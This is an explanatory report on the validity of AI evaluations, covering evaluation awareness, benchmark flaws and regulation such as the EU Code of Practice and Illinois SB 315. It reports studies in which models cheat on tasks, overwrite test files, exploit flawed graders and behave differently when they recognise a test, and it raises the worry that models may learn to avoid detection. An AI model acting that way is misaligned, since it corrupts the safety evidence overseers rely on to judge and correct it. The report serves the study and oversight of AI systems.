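An alignment test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it will ignore a warning in order to finish its task. The evaluator puts the model in an invented situation and assumes that it would behave the same way in a real one. If the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and acts on that knowledge, this assumption may fail. The result is then no longer valid evidence about ordinary use, even if nothing is wrong with the model's output or the grading.

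*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a model's behaviour can depend on signs of a test. In fragility, the model has simply learned habits that fit test-like inputs. In strategic dependence, the model pursues different aims depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. Both can produce identical behaviour in the test, so repeating the test can't tell them apart.

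Recent measurements show that models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator's readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The count includes awareness that the model never mentioned, but it depends on a judge's interpretation of the readings.

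In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures for a test of whether coding agents respect warnings. In 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested, but they said this in only 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases.

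All six models did worse in the test when they knew that someone was watching, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their performance depended on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it concerned respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick.

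That comparison could be misleading if the runs with a correct guess were easier in some other way, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

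*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect on the score. peralice added one line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down only slightly from 57%. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain announcement had none. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

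The two experiments mean that an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for awareness, because the OpenAI test made the models look worse than they were in use, while a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make that model look much better.

### Discard, separate or redesign

Discarding every run in which the model recognised the test would leave an unrepresentative sample, and possibly a small one. In the OpenAI study, it would have removed up to 83.7% of a model's runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give a model today. Discarding the recognised runs would therefore tend to remove the scenarios that matter most.

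Discarding runs in which the model recognised the test also depends on finding those runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes two measures of recognition. The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions a test without being asked, so it misses any recognition the model doesn't mention. For the prompted measure, evaluators ask the model to distinguish test transcripts from real ones, which shows whether it can recognise a test but not whether it was thinking about this during the task. The true rate of recognition probably lies between the two, so it makes sense to report both.

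*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. The evaluator in effect discarded all its results. This was more honest than publishing a reassuring score, but it left the public without that evaluator's judgement.

An evaluator can keep the data from runs in which the model recognised the test by reporting them separately. Suppose that awareness affects 43% of a model's runs and that the model behaves well in all the others. If the evaluator knows nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour without it could be anywhere from 0 to 43%. That range is too wide to support a decision, so she needs to measure the effect. She can run the same scenarios with and without a cue, as in the two experiments. She can also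 alter the model's internal activity to weaken its awareness, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* says can make behaviour more like that in real use. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for reporting how common awareness was but giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect.

More realistic tests would reduce the problem at its source. OpenAI has found this hard to sustain, according to Infobae, because stronger models more easily detect synthetic data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. They can do so even when the scenario comes from a real, anonymised conversation. Each generation of models may also detect tests that the previous one did not, so evaluators have to measure awareness again for every new model. They can also compare tests with real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely, but real use rarely includes the dangerous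 situations that alignment tests are for.

A better score on a test that models can recognise may be a reason for concern. peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most tasks in a benchmark designed to tempt models, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators could not settle this with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

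## Should validity checks be mandatory?

A rule requiring validity checks could take at least three forms. It could name the check, for example by requiring every developer of a docking program to report PoseBusters results. It could let developers choose a check but require them to show that it suits the task and report how often it makes mistakes. Or it could require them to publish the raw outputs so that others can run their own checks. Existing rules mostly ask for sound evaluation in general terms and for some disclosure, and none of those described here requires a gate.

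### What existing rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties, or show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to start in August 2026.

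The Code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free from methodological faults that could undermine them. External validity means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Like construct validity, both are properties of a whole evaluation, so neither determines whether a particular output deserves credit.

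The chapter lists detailed inspection of an agent's runs as one of many ways to demonstrate internal validity. It does not specify how developers should score a run that succeeded by breaking the rules. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three requirements, but they are only suggestions.

A compulsory gate would be a poor fit for the Code because the Code deals with dangerous capabilities, and a gate can make a dangerous model look safe. The chapter focuses more on scores that are too low. Signatories must try to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk of sandbagging, and they must give their evaluation teams the engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would lower the model's scores.

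Signatories also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The public gets only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Five samples can easily miss a fault. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. A random sample of five of those runs would have only about a 17% chance of including at least one of the 14, and an inspector would need to sample about 75 runs for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would have little reason to if it found no fault in the first five.

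Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It goes further than other American states' laws on advanced AI. From 2028, developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) must hire an independent auditor every year if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar laws without the audit. All three laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026).

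According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must assess whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. An audit could catch a developer that promised to search its test runs for cheating and then didn't. If the framework contains no such promise, the auditor could at most call that a gap. The law also encourages developers to match industry best practice in what they disclose, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that it does not require this.

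Much therefore depends on the wording of developers' frameworks, which can be very general. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) promises to maintain "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", which repeats the Code's terms. An auditor can't test much against such a general promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its risk levels by what a model could do, so METR had to judge for itself what GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs implied.

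The most specific official guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI advises evaluators to state the rules in the task and then search the transcripts, the records of what the agent did, for violations. If violations are rare, evaluators can discard the affected runs. If they are common, CAISI suggests having a model judge check every run and automatically mark violations as failures. A run would then have to pass the validity check to count as a success, but this approach is voluntary, and CAISI warns that no single fix suits every benchmark.

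A broader NIST draft on benchmark evaluations is also voluntary, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls its practices preliminary. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that releasing transcripts should be a prerequisite for evaluating whether agents are safe and follow rules. The most common violation the Princeton researchers found in customer-service transcripts was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal.

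### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Researchers have also written more detailed requirements for themselves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task.

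A patch that passes incomplete tests without fixing the bug shows a failure of outcome validity. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark and a predecessor of tau2-bench, shows a failure of task validity. Some of its customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks without knowing any ticketing rules. A gate on rule-breaking would not help, because doing nothing breaks no rule. The task itself would have to change, for instance by requiring the agent to explain its refusal.

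The checklist turns the two conditions into specific questions, such as whether agents can reach the correct answers and whether anyone has measured a model judge's agreement with people. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The researchers then measured the effect of some of the faults:

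| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | doing nothing passes the impossible requests | an idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | agents can overwrite the test files | an agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | the grader ignores irrelevant text, and its judge accepts some empty replies | performance overstated by 1.4 to 5.2% |
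| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites changed after the benchmark's release | one agent's score understated by 28 points |

The idle agent did better than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The first two rows show how much an agent could gain from the fault, but they do not show that real models exploited it. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an earlier team had reported. Typical errors may therefore be smaller than the most striking ones, but readers could not have told from the scores alone which benchmarks had large errors.

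The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This flaw had overstated performance by 32.5%.

Some researchers already use the checklist voluntarily. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies its three parts to a new benchmark of research agents. A separate agent calculates the scores on data hidden from the agent under test, and another inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers say the main gap is the lack of a human baseline. Their assessment is useful to readers, but they were assessing their own benchmark, and makers of poor benchmarks have less reason to assess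 theirs.

### Precedents in structural biology

Structural biologists have long combined compulsory disclosure with standard checks. Since 2008, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, has required crystallographers to deposit their experimental data along with the structure. Since the mid-2010s it has also published a validation report on each crystal structure, which compares it with others in the archive on measures such as collisions between atoms, unusual geometry and fit to the data. The check is compulsory, but a poor result does not in itself keep a structure out of the archive.

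*Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore et al., 2017) reports that the geometric quality of protein structures had improved over the previous decade and that a growing number of journals required validation reports. Much of the improvement came before the archive started publishing these reports. Better software and crystallographers' own use of similar checks probably explain part of it.

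A case from 2007 provides more direct evidence for the value of depositing data. Other crystallographers re-examined the data behind a published structure of the immune protein C3b and found no sign of the disordered water that fills the gaps in a real protein crystal. A validation report based only on the structure's geometry would not have revealed this. The author's university later concluded that this structure and several others were probably fabricated.

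Docking researchers adopted PoseBusters without a legal requirement. Within three years of its release, developers of new models were routinely reporting how many of their poses were both accurate and PB-valid, and some, including Boltz-1x's, steered their models towards valid poses. But PoseBusters is free, runs automatically and needs no answer key, and its first results reflected badly on several well-known programs. Voluntary adoption is less likely where a check needs experts or where outsiders can't run the model.

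### Why developers may not check voluntarily

Developers of commercial models have a reason to avoid strict checks, because a company that counts rule-breaking runs as failures will look worse than a rival that counts them as successes. The difference can be very large, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Each company might accept strict checks if its competitors had to use them too, which a law could require.

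Readers also can't correct for faults they don't know about. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified either setting, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted. If those evaluators had published only their scores, CAISI might have gone on making an unfair comparison.

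These arguments justify some kind of compulsory reporting, but not the same scoring rule everywhere. For safety evaluations, a rule would have to require both bounds described in the previous section. The EU and Illinois rules concern severe risks from a few companies' models. They do not cover a docking program or a force field, and would not force a company to gate the coding score in a product announcement.

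### Outdated checks and expensive reviews

Naming a check in law risks fixing it in place while models change. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended updating it about every two years. METR's time-horizon method went from usable to unreliable for the newest models within seven months. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks went out of date without any change to the benchmark, because the websites they depended on had changed.

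A mandate could also make a mistake harder to fix. CAISI found that its instructions for CVE-Bench had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability. This ruled out downloading the target program's source code, which human security researchers often do. CAISI could rewrite the rule itself, but if the rule had been part of a regulation, evaluators would have had to keep failing agents for sensible work until the regulation changed. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a field that changes so quickly.

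Expert review is also expensive. The experts in the QEDBENCH study needed about 45 minutes per proof. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford this, but a university group that built a benchmark with one grant may not. Even CAISI found it infeasible to read every transcript by hand and used language models as reviewers, which brings back the problem of measuring the judge's errors.

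Lawmakers have dealt with cost mainly by limiting who is covered. Illinois requires audits only of companies above a revenue threshold, and the Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. These limits protect small groups but leave their results unchecked unless a journal, funder or customer asks for checks.

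### Publishing the outputs instead

A duty to publish outputs avoids some of these problems, because anyone can apply a new check to old results. SWE-bench hosts the transcripts for its leaderboard entries. When people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's saved history, they searched the transcripts to see how much this had affected the rankings. Readers can also replace a published check that is wrong and recalculate the score.

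Publishing files also costs a small group far less than hiring experts, but someone still has to examine the files. That can take a long time, as with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Disclosure works best when a program can do most of the checking or competitors have a reason to look for faults.

Some outputs should not be public. If developers release every question and answer, later models can train on them, and the benchmark loses its value. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret. Answers about biological weapons could help an attacker, so a regulator or auditor should receive them in confidence. Developers may also have legitimate trade secrets, but they can still describe the test settings and how they reviewed the runs.

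A developer that chooses which outputs to release can choose flattering ones. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a complete log of runs and picking the sample itself. It should also choose the sample size according to how rare a fault it needs to find.

Even with complete outputs, readers can't tell how far to trust the developer's own check. When a score supports a decision about releasing a model or buying it for a hospital, the developer should also have to report the check's false acceptances and false rejections on a sample of that model's outputs. Experts must label the sample, which takes more work than disclosure, so it makes sense to reserve this requirement for such decisions. The case for naming a specific check in law is weaker, because journals and benchmark makers can require one, such as PoseBusters, and revise the requirement much more quickly than lawmakers can.

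### Who would verify compliance?

In the EU, the AI Office would have to read what companies send it. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and warned that it seemed to lack the capacity to follow the newest developments. The European Commission says the Code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on how to report rule-breaking runs without a new law.

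The Code also requires independent external evaluators in most cases, and they must have no financial dependence on the developer. But a developer can go ahead without one if it searched early and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors with the right skills are also scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build that expertise. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit,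 $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

A government body can also run the test itself, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of the results. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden data prevents a model from memorising the answers, but an agent could still exploit a fault in the grader during the test, so NIST would have to check the transcripts of any agents it tested.
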